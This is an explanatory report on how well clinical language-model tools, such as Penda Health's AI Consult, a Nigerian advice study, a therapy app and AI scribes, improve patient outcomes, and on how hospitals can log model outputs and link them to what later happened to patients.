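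The published reductions imply that reviewers found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool, yet only 4.3% of the patients in that group who answered the telephone still felt unwell. Most of these errors therefore did not stop patients from feeling better within eight days. Even if treatment errors had caused all the lingering illnesses, 13% fewer errors would have lowered the share only to about 3.8%. The share in the group with the tool was also 3.8%, but the study was too small to distinguish the difference between the groups from chance.

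Korom and colleagues also compared ratings with whether individual patients later sought care elsewhere. Of the patients whom reviewers judged to have received inappropriate medicine, 7.9% sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate medicine. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients judge a visit by whether they get the medicine they feel they need. Alternatively, patients who clearly needed medicine may have been sicker and so more likely to seek further care. In either case, a clinic that counted visits elsewhere as a bad outcome would have found that inappropriate prescribing was associated with better outcomes.

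### The randomised trial

Researchers from Kenya and Britain, joined by some of the same Penda staff, then ran a cluster-randomised trial with a more reliable measure of patients' health. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the analysis.

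The trial ran from 22 April to 16 July 2025 in 16 clinics. It involved 103 clinical officers, 52 with the tool and 51 without, and 9,691 of their patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned hospital or emergency care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a life-threatening event or death. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14 and lost touch with 90 of them. Two Kenyan family doctors from a panel of six then reviewed each reported problem without knowing whether the officer had the tool.

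The same panel rated the records of 2,000 visits. In the table, odds ratios above 1 favour the tool for ratings and process measures, and odds ratios below 1 favour it for patient outcomes.

| Measure | Kind of measure | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate diagnosis | Reviewers' rating | 1.74 (1.28 to 2.36) |
| Comprehensive note | Reviewers' rating | 1.68 (1.24 to 2.27) |
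| Appropriate treatment plan | Reviewers' rating | 1.71 (1.25 to 2.34) |
| Correct use of antibiotics for fever | Process measure | 0.86 (0.48 to 1.55) |
| New diagnosis of high blood pressure | Process measure | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.08) |
| Treatment failure within 14 days | Patient outcome | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Death or hospital admission | Patient outcome | 0.77 (0.30 to 1.94) |

All three ratings improved clearly, but neither patient outcome differed significantly, and patients in both groups were equally satisfied. The analysis included only 31 deaths and admissions, so it provides little evidence about whether the tool prevents or causes rare, serious harm.

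The process measures are harder to reconcile with the ratings. Officers with the tool were no more likely to use antibiotics correctly for fever, start treatment for high blood pressure or identify malnourished children. If their diagnoses and treatment choices were better, some of these common decisions should have changed. Some of the comparisons were small, and the one on fever included only 315 patients, so the tool may have produced gains that the researchers could not detect. It may also have helped mainly with other conditions, or improved officers' written reasoning without changing what they did.

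Spending on antibiotics did fall, by an average of 15 US cents per patient, while the model cost 4 cents. The savings may have come from cheaper drugs, since the share of patients with fever who received antibiotics barely changed.

### How the crude rates and the adjusted ratio can disagree

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the group with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the group without it (2.0%). These counts give an odds ratio of 1.08, meaning the odds of failure were slightly higher with the tool. The published ratio of 0.77 indicates lower odds with the tool because the researchers adjusted for the clinic and the officer each patient saw.

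Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), an NPR report, describes the result as "a 23% decrease in treatment failures" that was not statistically significant. The 23% refers to the adjusted odds of treatment failure. Slightly more patients had a treatment failure in the group with the tool than in the group without it, though readers could easily take the report to mean that fewer did.

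The share of patients who saw an officer with the tool varied widely between clinics. At Kawangware, 329 of the patients in the analysis saw an officer with the tool and 24 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. In the 2025 study, Penda had divided the officers evenly within each clinic. For the trial, a statistician randomised officers in blocks of four, six or eight, and the paper mentions no balancing by clinic. With about six officers per clinic, chance can easily put most of one clinic's patients in the same group.

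This matters if some clinics have sicker patients than others. For example, clinic A might have many seriously ill patients and clinic B only a few, while most of the officers with the tool happen to work at clinic A.

| | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 45 of 1,500 (3.0%) | 20 of 500 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 4 of 500 (0.8%) | 15 of 1,500 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 49 of 2,000 (2.45%) | 35 of 2,000 (1.75%) |

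Patients do better with the tool at both clinics, with odds ratios of 0.74 and 0.80. Combining the clinics' data makes the tool appear harmful, because three-quarters of its patients came from the clinic where treatment fails more often. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox.

The trial's statistical model gives each clinic its own underlying failure rate, so it mostly compares patients within the same clinic. It also gives each officer a separate rate, which stops one busy officer with many failures from dominating the result. This method is standard for trials that randomise clinicians, and there is good reason to prefer its estimate to the crude rates.

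Agweyu and colleagues do not comment on the reversal. The uneven spread probably explains it, but we cannot confirm this because they give the number of patients in each group at each clinic and not the number of failures. They report that the estimate favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics. This is weaker support than it seems, because their statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average and the interval for each clinic was wide.

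### What officers did with the red warnings

The tool can help patients only if officers act on good advice and reject bad advice. The trial's panel examined 1,000 red warnings to see whether they did. The panel judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of cases and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2%. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%.

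The panel considered the officer's decision clinically justified in only 28.4% of cases. Ignored warnings could account for at most 232 of the 716 unjustified decisions. Officers fully followed only 195 warnings, so in at least 289 of the unjustified decisions they had followed part of the advice. The paper does not break down which parts they followed, but an officer might, for example, add a missing detail to the note and leave the prescription unchanged, which would improve the record more than the treatment.

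Coaching seems to help. In the 2025 study, Korom and colleagues tracked how often visits ended with a red warning unresolved. They also ran the software silently for officers without the tool, to count the warnings those officers would have received. The share of visits with unresolved red warnings was initially 35% to 40% in both groups. After Penda began coaching, it fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others. In the trial, the researchers added no incentives to use the tool because they wanted to see how it performed in ordinary care.

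Following more of the advice is not always better. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* describes a review of 1,469 records from July to September 2024, when 16 Kenyan clinics were using an earlier system of this kind. Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of visits. The reviewers found actively harmful advice in 115 visits (7.8%), and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the final record. But in 118 visits, clinicians who used the advice completely removed a risk from their original notes.

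Penda's own staff had found no harmful advice in a random sample of 100 cases from the first version of AI Consult. At a rate of 7.8%, about eight of those cases would have contained harmful advice. Either the tool performed differently in the two periods or the reviewers judged harm differently. If the reviewers did, that is a problem for any hospital that relies on expert ratings.

### The Nigerian study

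*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) compared reviewers who had only read about patients with physicians who had examined them. The study covered 660 visits to two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Each patient first saw a community health worker with a three-year diploma, who drafted a plan with a diagnosis, tests and prescriptions. A language model commented on the draft, and the health worker could then revise it. The researchers therefore had each patient's plan from before and after the model's advice.

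No patient was treated on the model's advice, because every patient went on to see a physician who examined them independently and decided on their treatment. The study could therefore measure whether the health worker's plans improved, but not whether patients recovered faster. After deciding on treatment, the physician rated the plans the health worker had written before and after seeing the model's advice, without being told which was which. Until late February 2025, a software error always placed the original plan first, so Abaluck and colleagues used only the physicians' ratings from the 491 later visits, for which they had up to 450 complete pairs.

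The health workers used the advice to change the prescription for 54% of patients, the diagnosis for 41% and the tests for 33%. After 95% of visits, they said the model had helped them provide better care.

Three academic physicians from Kano then reviewed the plans for 59 of the patients, with two reviewers per patient. The table shows how often each kind of physician found an error. Its confidence intervals were calculated from the published standard errors.

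| Who rated the plans | Plans with an error before the advice | Change after the advice, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| On-site physicians, 450 patients | 64% | −0.9 (−4.0 to 2.2) |
| On-site physicians, 59 patients | 93% | −3.6 (−13.0 to 5.8) |
| Academic physicians, the same 59 patients | 63% | −15.8 (−24.4 to −7.2) |

The academics saw a large improvement, but the physicians who had met the patients saw little or none. The 59 patients were not typical, because the researchers chose cases where the on-site physician had seen serious harm in the original plan or a big change between the two plans. The confidence intervals for the two groups of reviewers also overlap, so the size of their disagreement is uncertain.

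A manual check traced much of the disagreement to patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The model prompted health workers to address it, and the academics gave more credit for this than the on-site physicians did. The academics had more training and may have been right about the long-term risk. The on-site physicians had talked to the patients and may have had reason to doubt that more aggressive treatment would work. The academics had the physician's notes and the test results, so missing written information cannot fully explain their higher ratings.

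The researchers used laboratory tests to check, without relying on anyone's opinion, whether the model led health workers to test the right patients. They offered tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, including many whom the physician had not planned to test. The model led health workers to drop 30 malaria tests that would have been negative, which saved money, and one that would have been positive. In that case the model had advised treating the patient only if the test was positive, but the health worker deleted the test and kept the malaria drug in the plan. The model also led health workers to add 27 anaemia tests and 15 urine tests, but only one of each was positive. Patients were no more likely to get the right treatment for these three conditions with the model.

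Abaluck and colleagues used another model, GPT-5, to split the advice into individual recommendations, an average of 3.8 per patient. About 53% would have brought the health worker's plan closer to the physician's, and 35% would have moved it further away. Health workers followed a third of the recommendations, and 58% of those brought the plans closer. They were therefore only slightly better than chance at picking out the useful ones, even though the usual safeguard for such tools is that a person decides what to accept.

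### A therapy app studied in two ways

Some researchers have reported better outcomes among patients who used a language model. The group therapy study in Artsi and colleagues' review tested Limbic Care, a phone app that helps people with anxiety or depression do exercises between therapy sessions. Habicht, Dina and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI–Enabled Therapy Support Tool for Improved Clinical Outcomes and Patient Engagement*, compared 150 patients who used the app with 94 who used ordinary worksheets. All attended the same kind of group sessions in the UK's National Health Service.

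The app's users attended more sessions and were more likely to recover, meaning their symptom scores fell from above the threshold for illness to below it. Artsi and colleagues report a reduction in dropouts of 23 percentage points. These outcomes matter to patients, and therapy services routinely record them.

But the patients chose whether to use the app, and those who did may have been more motivated to begin with, so confounding is likely. Habicht and colleagues also found that heavier users did better, but patients who stay in therapy have more weeks to use the app, so their heavier use may partly result from staying. Most of the authors worked for Limbic, which makes the app.

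Limbic's researchers later ran a randomised trial with 540 American adults who had symptoms of anxiety or depression (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2026, *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*). For six weeks, one group used the app and the other used a digital workbook with the same lessons and exercises. The app group opened their material 2.4 times as often and spent 3.8 times as long on it, but anxiety and depression fell by similar amounts in both groups.

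The trial shows that people can use a tool far more without getting better any faster. It does not refute the earlier study, because the trial's participants were not in therapy and the app may work better alongside a therapist. As in the earlier study, participants who chose certain features of the app improved more, but McFadyen and colleagues treat this as an idea to test rather than proof of a benefit.

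*Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials* warns that researchers often compare an engaging chatbot with something minimal, such as a short leaflet. Patients may then report feeling better because they received attention and expected to improve. McFadyen and colleagues avoided much of this problem by giving both groups the same lessons.

### AI scribes and chatbots for patients

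Researchers have also tested AI scribes in randomised trials, but they measured outcomes for clinicians. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* reviews 13 studies of scribes, two of them randomised. In one of the trials, Lukac and colleagues assigned 238 physicians in 14 specialties to use one of two scribes, DAX Copilot or Nabla, or to write notes as usual. Physicians' task-load scores fell by 39.9 points with DAX Copilot and 31.7 with Nabla, and exhaustion also fell.

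Less rigorous studies found effects in the same direction. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* reports that burnout among clinicians in six US health systems fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with an AI scribe, but the study had no randomised comparison group. According to *Beyond Time Saved*, newer results are more modest. A multisite study found small reductions in time spent on records and a small rise in the number of visits per week.

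A less exhausted doctor may well give better care, and *Beyond Time Saved* notes that doctors with burnout report more medical errors. But this is a correlation, and a scribe can also introduce errors. The doctor in the invented heart failure visit would have finished his notes sooner and might have reported less burnout, even though his patient went to hospital because of the note. None of the measures in these scribe studies would have detected this harm.

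Trials of chatbots for patients have often measured only convenience or knowledge. In the hospital reception trial mentioned earlier, for example, the chatbot reduced repeated questions from 14.4% to 3.2% and negative emotions from 7.8% to 2.4%.

Blood pressure is a better test because it is easy to measure and closely related to later strokes and heart attacks. *Effectiveness of chatbot interventions in individuals for hypertension management* found nine studies, five of which reported blood pressure. Patients in one programme were more likely than those in usual care to have their blood pressure under control after six and twelve months, but two other studies found no significant difference between groups. This evidence is only partly relevant because the review includes older chatbots that follow fixed rules. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots in Chronic Disease Care* reports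 that one of these older chatbots improved patients' knowledge of blood pressure.

Trials of language models with harder outcomes are coming. *Nurse-Led Large Language Model Chatbot for Predicting and Preventing Complications* (Salini, Ajee and colleagues, August 2026) describes a plan for a randomised trial in patients recovering from heart bypass surgery. Complications are much more common after major surgery than after a clinic visit for a cough, so such a trial has a better chance of detecting a benefit.

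### Possible explanations for the gap

The Penda trial's results are consistent with either no effect on patients or a useful benefit, though a very large benefit is unlikely. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the tool led to five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. Across Penda's 400,000 visits a year, five fewer per 1,000 would mean 2,000 fewer failures.

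The researchers had designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. The 2025 study gave little reason to expect a drop that large. Even if errors in diagnosis or treatment caused every failure, reducing those errors by 13% to 16% would lower the failure rate only to about 1.7%. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's authors, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

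Another author, Alastair Denniston, says that many patients in primary care have conditions that clear up by themselves, so even much better reasoning may change outcomes only slightly (University of Birmingham, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*). This fits the 2025 figures, in which reviewers found errors in most treatment plans but nearly all the patients who answered the telephone felt better.

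An AI system that was not a language model has reduced deaths among sicker patients. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a randomised trial with 15,965 hospital patients, in which software read heart tracings and warned doctors about patients at high risk of death. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the group with warnings had died, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The trial shows that advice to clinicians can save lives when it concerns a specific danger that enough patients face.

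Fourteen days may also have been too short to detect some benefits. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR about a four-month-old boy who she had thought had a cold. The tool prompted her to check his heart, she heard a murmur-like whoosh, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. The benefit to that child could last for decades, and a phone call after two weeks would miss most of it. The same applies to treating high blood pressure and diabetes. But officers with the tool did not diagnose or treat more high blood pressure in the trial, so there is little sign of a long-term benefit for that condition.

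Officers' limited use of the advice probably also weakened the effect. Contact between the two groups might have weakened it too, because they worked in the same clinics and could pass on what they had learned. The trial also began four days after the 2025 study ended, so some officers in the group without the tool had probably used it already. Korom and colleagues had found that officers who used the tool learned to avoid some red warnings before they appeared. If those habits lasted, the trial compared officers who had the tool with some who had already learned from it. But limited use cannot explain the Nigerian results, where health workers changed most of their prescriptions and the on-site physicians saw almost no improvement.

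Several findings suggest that the ratings partly reward good documentation. The largest improvement in the 2025 study was in history-taking, the part of care that depends most on what the officer writes down. By the end of the study, officers with the tool wrote notes of about 600 characters, compared with 490 for officers without it. Korom and colleagues also had two OpenAI models rate the visits. Treatment errors were 19% and 22% lower with the tool in the models' ratings, and 13% lower in the doctors' ratings. Korom and colleagues raise the possibility of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people work towards it. The officers had been adjusting their notes in response to one language model's feedback before other models rated the visits.

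Reviewers also disagreed with one another. In the 2025 study, agreement between pairs of doctors on whether a treatment plan contained an error was only 0.22, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A rating this inconsistent cannot predict an individual patient's outcome well, even if the average rating over thousands of visits is informative.

There could easily be a small real benefit that the ratings overstate, which would fit the Penda and Nigerian results better than any single explanation. A hospital that sees ratings rise therefore has reason to check whether outcomes improved, but can't assume that they did. Agweyu and colleagues plan to release the individual ratings for their 2,000 reviewed visits, together with patients' outcomes, within a year of publication. Other researchers could then check whether treatment failed less often after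 highly rated visits. At the trial's overall rate, though, treatment would have failed for only about 40 of those 2,000 patients, so a weak or moderate relationship would be hard to detect.

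## Joining a model's output to what later happened to the patient

Agweyu and colleagues can publish doctors' ratings alongside patients' outcomes because they saved both during their trial and could match each to a visit. To do the same, a hospital needs a saved copy of what the model wrote, a record of what later happened to the patient, and a reliable way to match the two, called linkage. According to IHI's *AI Monitoring*, no off-the-shelf product yet tracks a model's performance continuously, and most organisations rely on manual audits and periodic reviews.

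### What to save each time the model runs

Computers have long used a standard called syslog to record events such as logins and crashes. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes an equivalent for medicine called MedLog. Every time a model runs, MedLog creates a record with nine fields, which the software fills in stages. The first message gives the record a number and saves the time, model, user, patient and input, so a record exists even if the model fails before it answers. Later messages use the same number to add the output, any feedback and, perhaps weeks afterwards, the outcome.

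The invented patient with heart failure can illustrate what such a record might contain. Suppose the hospital sends her home on 40 mg of furosemide a day, half the dose that made her fall. A week later she writes through the patient portal that she feels dizzy when she stands up and asks whether to keep taking the tablets. The clinic's medication list still shows 80 mg. A model drafts a reply, and a nurse corrects it.

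| MedLog field | Entry for this reply |
|---|---|
| Header | Record 48213, created on 9 March 2026 at 08:14 |
| Model | Name and dated release of the model, version 12 of the clinic's prompt, settings |
| User | Portal software, which requested the draft; staff number of the nurse who opened it |
| Target | Patient number, message number, number of the recent hospital stay |
| Inputs | Her message, the prompt, the last clinic note, and the medication list as it stood at 08:14 (80 mg) |
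| Internal artifacts | The search that found the note and the list but missed the hospital's discharge letter |
| Outputs | The full draft, which tells her to keep taking 80 mg and stand up slowly; shown to the nurse at 09:02 |
| Outcomes | Nurse started from the draft, changed 80 mg to 40 mg and added an appointment; reply sent at 09:06; blood test ordered at 09:07; no fall or admission in this hospital's records after 30 days, other hospitals not checked |
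| Feedback | None |

The patient got safe advice and came to no harm, so the model would appear to have done well if the clinic looked only at the outcome. But the saved draft shows that the model repeated a dangerous dose, and the saved input shows where the dose came from. The clinic would miss both the error and its source if it kept only the final reply.

Hospitals need to know whether anyone saw a model's output, but MedLog has no separate field for this. In the study *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*, the software wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that received no response. A hospital that logged only whether a draft existed would count all of those patients as having had help from AI. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* describes more than 55,000 messages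 to which clinicians could reply by starting from the draft, starting from scratch or using their usual reply screen. A clinician who read the draft and then started from scratch may still have borrowed from it, so the log should record both what appeared on the screen and which button the clinician pressed.

*Poetic or Prosaic?* studied 30 primary care doctors during a staged introduction of drafted replies, with a baseline period when the drafts stayed hidden. Hidden drafts show what the model would have written for patients whose doctors worked without it, but only if the log marks them as hidden. Access can differ from the plan even in a trial. In the Kenyan trial, a temporary configuration error gave some officers in the control group access to the tool, which led to 45 protocol violations.

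Noori and colleagues tested MedLog in four places, and their results from an intensive care unit in Bern, Switzerland, show why the inputs are worth saving. The software there predicted whether a patient's circulation or breathing was about to fail, and was not a language model. Among patients whose circulation did fail within the next eight hours, the average predicted risk was 0.18 when the last laboratory result was less than two hours old, but 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. A doctor could easily have taken the falling score as good news. Tests before release had suggested only a minor problem, partly because they left out the moments when results were missing. The researchers found the larger problem by comparing the age of each result, the score and what happened to the patient.

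To save space, the Bern log stored pointers to the hospital's database instead of copies of the data. This works if the database keeps old versions. Without them, the pointer to the medication list in the example of the drafted reply would be misleading once someone had corrected the dose, because anyone who followed it would see 40 mg and not know why the model had written 80 mg.

None of the four pilots linked a language model's output to a patient's health. The only one with a language model was in San Diego, where the model answered questions for a report on the quality of sepsis care. Noori and colleagues found that its repeated answers agreed 95.4% of the time on average. When they asked whether a note showed that the patient had already left hospital, the model contradicted itself at least once for 36.6% of patients. These figures are useful for judging the model, but they do not measure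 whether patients with sepsis recovered.

### Drafts and recordings that disappear

An AI scribe's draft note is often the first record to be lost. Physicians Practice (2026) points out that a scribe produces a live audio stream, an interim transcript, a draft note and data about the visit, and that the vendor holds all of these. The hospital's record keeps the version the doctor signed. Without the draft, nobody can tell whether the model wrote a false statement or the doctor added it, or how many errors doctors caught.

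How long the recording and transcript are kept depends on the organisation. Oman Observer's *Your doctor is using AI to take notes. What could go wrong?* gives the periods for UCLA Health and Microsoft's Dragon Copilot. The other periods in the table come from a UCSF Health patient information page and two vendors' policies, Insight Health's *Data retention in Aura AI Scribe* and Commure's *Data retention policy*.

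| Organisation or product | What it keeps | How long |
|---|---|---|
| UCLA Health | Audio and transcript | 14 days |
| UCSF Health | Recording | Up to 30 days |
| Insight Health | Scribe's data on the visit | 30, 60 or 90 days, as the customer chooses |
| Dragon Copilot | Audio and transcript | Up to 90 days |
| Commure | Audio, transcript and generated text | 6 years |

In the first heart failure example, a colleague doubled the dose a week after the visit, and the patient then fell and spent four days in hospital. Under a 14-day limit on keeping recordings, the one in which she said she had stopped her tablets would be deleted at about the time she left hospital. Anyone who later investigated the fall would find a signed note and a medication list that agreed with each other but were both wrong. Insight Health keeps some log data for six years, but without patient information, so a hospital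 could not use it to find her.

*Digital Exhaust or Digital Gold?* (2025), a post on IPCSG's patients' blog, summarizes an article on this problem by Katherine Goodman and Daniel Morgan in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They believe that most US institutions, and perhaps all, delete transcripts once the note is final, mainly because the institutions fear that lawyers could use them in malpractice cases. They base this on conversations with colleagues and discussions in professional networks, since hospitals do not publish their policies. At least one vendor, Commure, keeps the material much longer, for six years. Goodman and Morgan also note that AI companies may keep copies without patients' names to develop new products. Such copies could help a company improve its scribe, but they would be hard to match to a later hospital admission.

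Hospitals have good reasons to delete recordings. They contain private remarks, some about relatives who never agreed to the recording, and *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents* notes that a verbatim transcript can create legal trouble if it differs from the signed note. In *Using ambient AI in clinical consultations*, Misrai, Bruchon and colleagues (2026) suggest a compromise in which the hospital keeps the audio until the clinician has checked the transcript, or for a short fixed period in which reviewers can sample it, and then keeps only a transcript with the patient's identity replaced by a code. The NHS's *Guidance for IG professionals* is compatible with this, since it allows deletion after a clinician signs the summary unless the organisation needs the recording to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy.

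Hospitals also have to decide where to store the outputs and logs they keep. The lawyer Alaap Shah, in Epstein Becker Green's *Jim Flynn and Alaap Shah Quoted in Healthcare IT News*, would keep text that a clinician has reviewed in the medical record, and store drafts and technical logs separately. Noori and colleagues similarly suggest holding the log outside the legal medical record. Either arrangement lets hospitals link outputs to outcomes if the medical record and the separate files contain the same patient and visit numbers.

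### Logs that keep only the unusual cases

A hospital could save storage space by keeping full details only after an update, for a random sample, or when something looks risky. Noori and colleagues allow all three but warn that keeping only the risky cases gives a distorted picture. Slow, undramatic failures may never look risky enough to be kept.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a scenario in which this would matter. A health system introduces an assistant that drafts visit summaries and follow-up plans. Several months later, its patient safety office notices a cluster of patients who waited too long for follow-up after an abnormal scan or blood test. Investigators would want to see whether the drafts had left out the follow-up or clinicians had deleted it. They would also need the visits where follow-up happened on time, because 12 delayed cases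 that all involved the assistant might be alarming in 200 visits but unremarkable in 20,000.

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about self-driving cars. A company whose cars drive more miles has more opportunities to crash, so the number of reported crashes alone cannot show whose cars are safer. For a language model in a hospital, the equivalent of miles is the number of outputs staff saw. Getting that number requires a complete log or a properly random sample of one.

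### Updates that nobody announces

A supplier can change the model behind a product without changing the product's name. If the hospital logs only "AI scribe", it will mix results from before and after the change. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) cites a test in which GPT-4 answered the same radiology exam questions twice, several months apart, and chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. Some of that could be ordinary variation between runs, and GPT-4 is now an old model, but a hospital that had not recorded the version could not distinguish such variation from the effect of a model change.

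The prompt also needs a version number. In the study of drafted replies, clinicians used 12% of drafts before the team refined the prompts and 20% afterwards. Agweyu and colleagues published the prompt and settings for the Kenyan tool. The tool used the May 2025 release of GPT-4o with a temperature of 0.1, a setting that controls how much the answers vary.

*Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues, 2025) recommends checking a log by replaying it. The team feeds a saved input into the saved version of the software and checks whether it makes the same decision. This suits algorithms that a research team runs itself. A hospital using a supplier's language model may not be able to reproduce an output this way, because the supplier may have withdrawn the old version, and even the same version may word its answer differently. The hospital therefore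 has to save the text that the clinician saw.

### Chatbots outside the record system

When a doctor types a question into a chatbot on her own phone, the hospital's log doesn't record it. Noori and colleagues acknowledge that MedLog would miss this use, so its records would understate how much staff use AI. Unrecorded use also makes any comparison between aided and unaided visits less reliable, because some visits that the hospital counts as unaided will have involved a model.

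Patients use chatbots too. Most health tools sold directly to the public do not connect with the organisations that provide care, according to *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow*, a report by Angus, Khera and colleagues of a 2025 meeting held by the medical journal *JAMA*. If the woman with heart failure had asked a chatbot about her dizziness instead of writing to the clinic, the company would have her question and the chatbot's answer but would probably never learn whether she fell, while the hospital would know about the fall but not the advice.

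For approved tools, a visible label can serve as a backup. Becker's Hospital Review's *Should health systems disclose when they're using AI?* reports that UC San Diego Health adds a line to AI-drafted replies telling patients that software generated part of the message and a named clinician reviewed it. The health system did this to be open, but the line also stays in the sent message. A researcher could search for it years later, although it does not show what the draft said.

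### Who holds each part

In the Kenyan trial, EasyClinic supplied the record system and connected it to the model, Penda Health ran the clinics and helped design the tool, and OpenAI supplied the model. The software removed names, contact details and national identification numbers before sending anything to the model. This protected patients, but it also meant that only the Kenyan side could link a piece of advice to the patient it concerned.

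Most hospitals face a similar division. The table gives the usual pattern, though contracts differ.

| Who | What they usually have | What they usually lack |
|---|---|---|
| AI laboratory | The exact model release, and for a time the text sent to it and its answers | The patient's identity, the clinician's decision, the outcome |
| Software vendor | Recordings, transcripts, prompts, retrieved documents, drafts | What happened after the visit |
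| Hospital | The patient's identity, signed notes, orders, test results, its own admissions | Deleted drafts, details of model updates, care elsewhere |
| Other hospitals and insurers | Later admissions, treatments and bills | Any sign that a model was involved |

A company that supplies both a hospital's record system and its AI can more easily link a draft to later test results, because both pass through the same software. A hospital with several suppliers can get some of the same advantage by routing requests through a gateway, a program that copies everything that passes between its own systems and the models. Noori and colleagues recommend this because it requires no change to the models. A gateway would not record the use of an AI scribe that sends audio straight from a doctor's phone to the vendor.

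Lin and colleagues also point out that the company with the most complete data on how people use a system often has an interest in the results of evaluating it. They do not dismiss evaluations by such companies, because outsiders may lack the data to do better. But a hospital that depends on its vendor for the drafts, the version history and the number of uses cannot easily check the vendor's account. The law also limits what each organisation may share, even when all of them are willing.

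### Where outcomes come from

Once the hospital has the output, it needs to find out what happened to the patient. It can use six kinds of source, which differ mainly in how soon the information is available and which patients are missing from it.

| Source | Delay | Main gaps | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's own records | Hours to days | Care elsewhere, symptoms nobody wrote down | Low once analysts have built the search |
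| Insurance claims | Usually weeks to months | Uninsured patients, changes of insurer, anything without a bill, how ill the patient felt | Access fees and analysts' time |
| Death registers | Weeks to more than a year | Every outcome except death, errors in the recorded cause | Low per patient, plus the work of applying and matching |
| Follow-up calls | Days or weeks, as planned | People who do not answer, faulty memory | Staff time for every patient |
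| Symptom questionnaires | Same day | People who stop attending or filling them in | Low where they are already routine |
| Expert adjudication | Weeks after the event | Events that no other source has found | High, because doctors review each case |

How many patients follow-up calls reach depends heavily on the effort put into them. Most patients in Penda's 2025 study did not respond. In the trial that followed, research assistants called unreached patients again every day, if necessary until two weeks after the last patient's follow-up had ended, and fewer than 1% of patients were lost to follow-up. Few clinics could afford to do this for every patient.

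In expert adjudication, doctors decide whether an event counts as the outcome. A patient may return to a clinic because the treatment failed or because she has caught something new, and a computer search for return visits would count both. In the Kenyan trial, two doctors separately reviewed a standard summary of each event and also judged whether the event was related to the original illness. A third doctor decided if they could not agree. None of them saw the model's advice, which could have swayed them.

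Within one hospital, software can match the model's log to the outcome by patient number. Another hospital or a death register may use different numbers, so analysts have to compare names, dates of birth and addresses. A strict matching rule will miss someone who has moved house or changed her name, and a loose one may link her to a stranger's hospital admission. If these errors are equally common among patients whose clinicians used the model and patients whose clinicians did not, they tend to hide a real difference between the two groups.

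The analysts then have to decide which output to link to each outcome. The Bern software produced a new prediction every five minutes, and the log held 223,840 records from 212 admissions, an average of more than 1,000 each. One patient's death should not be counted as 1,000 deaths, so Noori and colleagues grouped all the records from each patient when they calculated confidence intervals. A patient with a long illness might have dozens of AI-drafted notes and replies, and an evaluation would usually have to count her once, starting from the first visit at which the tool was available.

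Even a correct match shows only that an event came after the model's output, not that the output caused it. In Bern, 74% of patients had a particular blood test within four hours of an alarm, compared with 60% at randomly chosen times. The alarm may have prompted the test, or the doctor may have noticed the same deterioration independently. Noori and colleagues suggest that the log should record how strong each link is. A doctor's statement that she ordered a test because of the model's advice would then count for more than the fact that the test came soon afterwards.

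### Care received elsewhere

When a patient goes to another hospital, the first hospital's records may show only that she did not come back, just as they would if she had recovered. This is why the example record for the drafted reply includes a note that nobody had checked other hospitals, instead of just listing no admissions.

If the same share of admissions is missing with and without the tool, the comparison remains roughly fair, although it includes fewer events. It becomes biased if the tool changes where patients go. Suppose a clinic compares two groups of 1,000 patients, and 100 in each group are admitted to hospital. Without the tool, 30 of them go to other hospitals, so the clinic's own hospital records 70 admissions. With the tool, drafted replies more often include advice to go to the nearest emergency department, so 45 go elsewhere and the clinic's hospital records 55. The tool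 appears to have cut admissions by 21%, even though both groups had 100.

Insurance claims can fill this gap for patients who stay with the same insurer, and phone calls can fill it for those who answer. An organisation that both insures its patients and runs their hospitals has an advantage because it receives the bills when those patients are treated elsewhere. National data networks could also fill the gap, on a larger scale.

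### Services that score symptoms at every session

Talking therapy avoids many of these problems. In services that ask patients to fill in a short questionnaire about depression or anxiety at every session, the outcome is in the same record as the treatment. Staff don't have to search another hospital's files, and they can see within weeks whether scores are falling. This helps explain why the early study of Limbic Care could report recovery rates.

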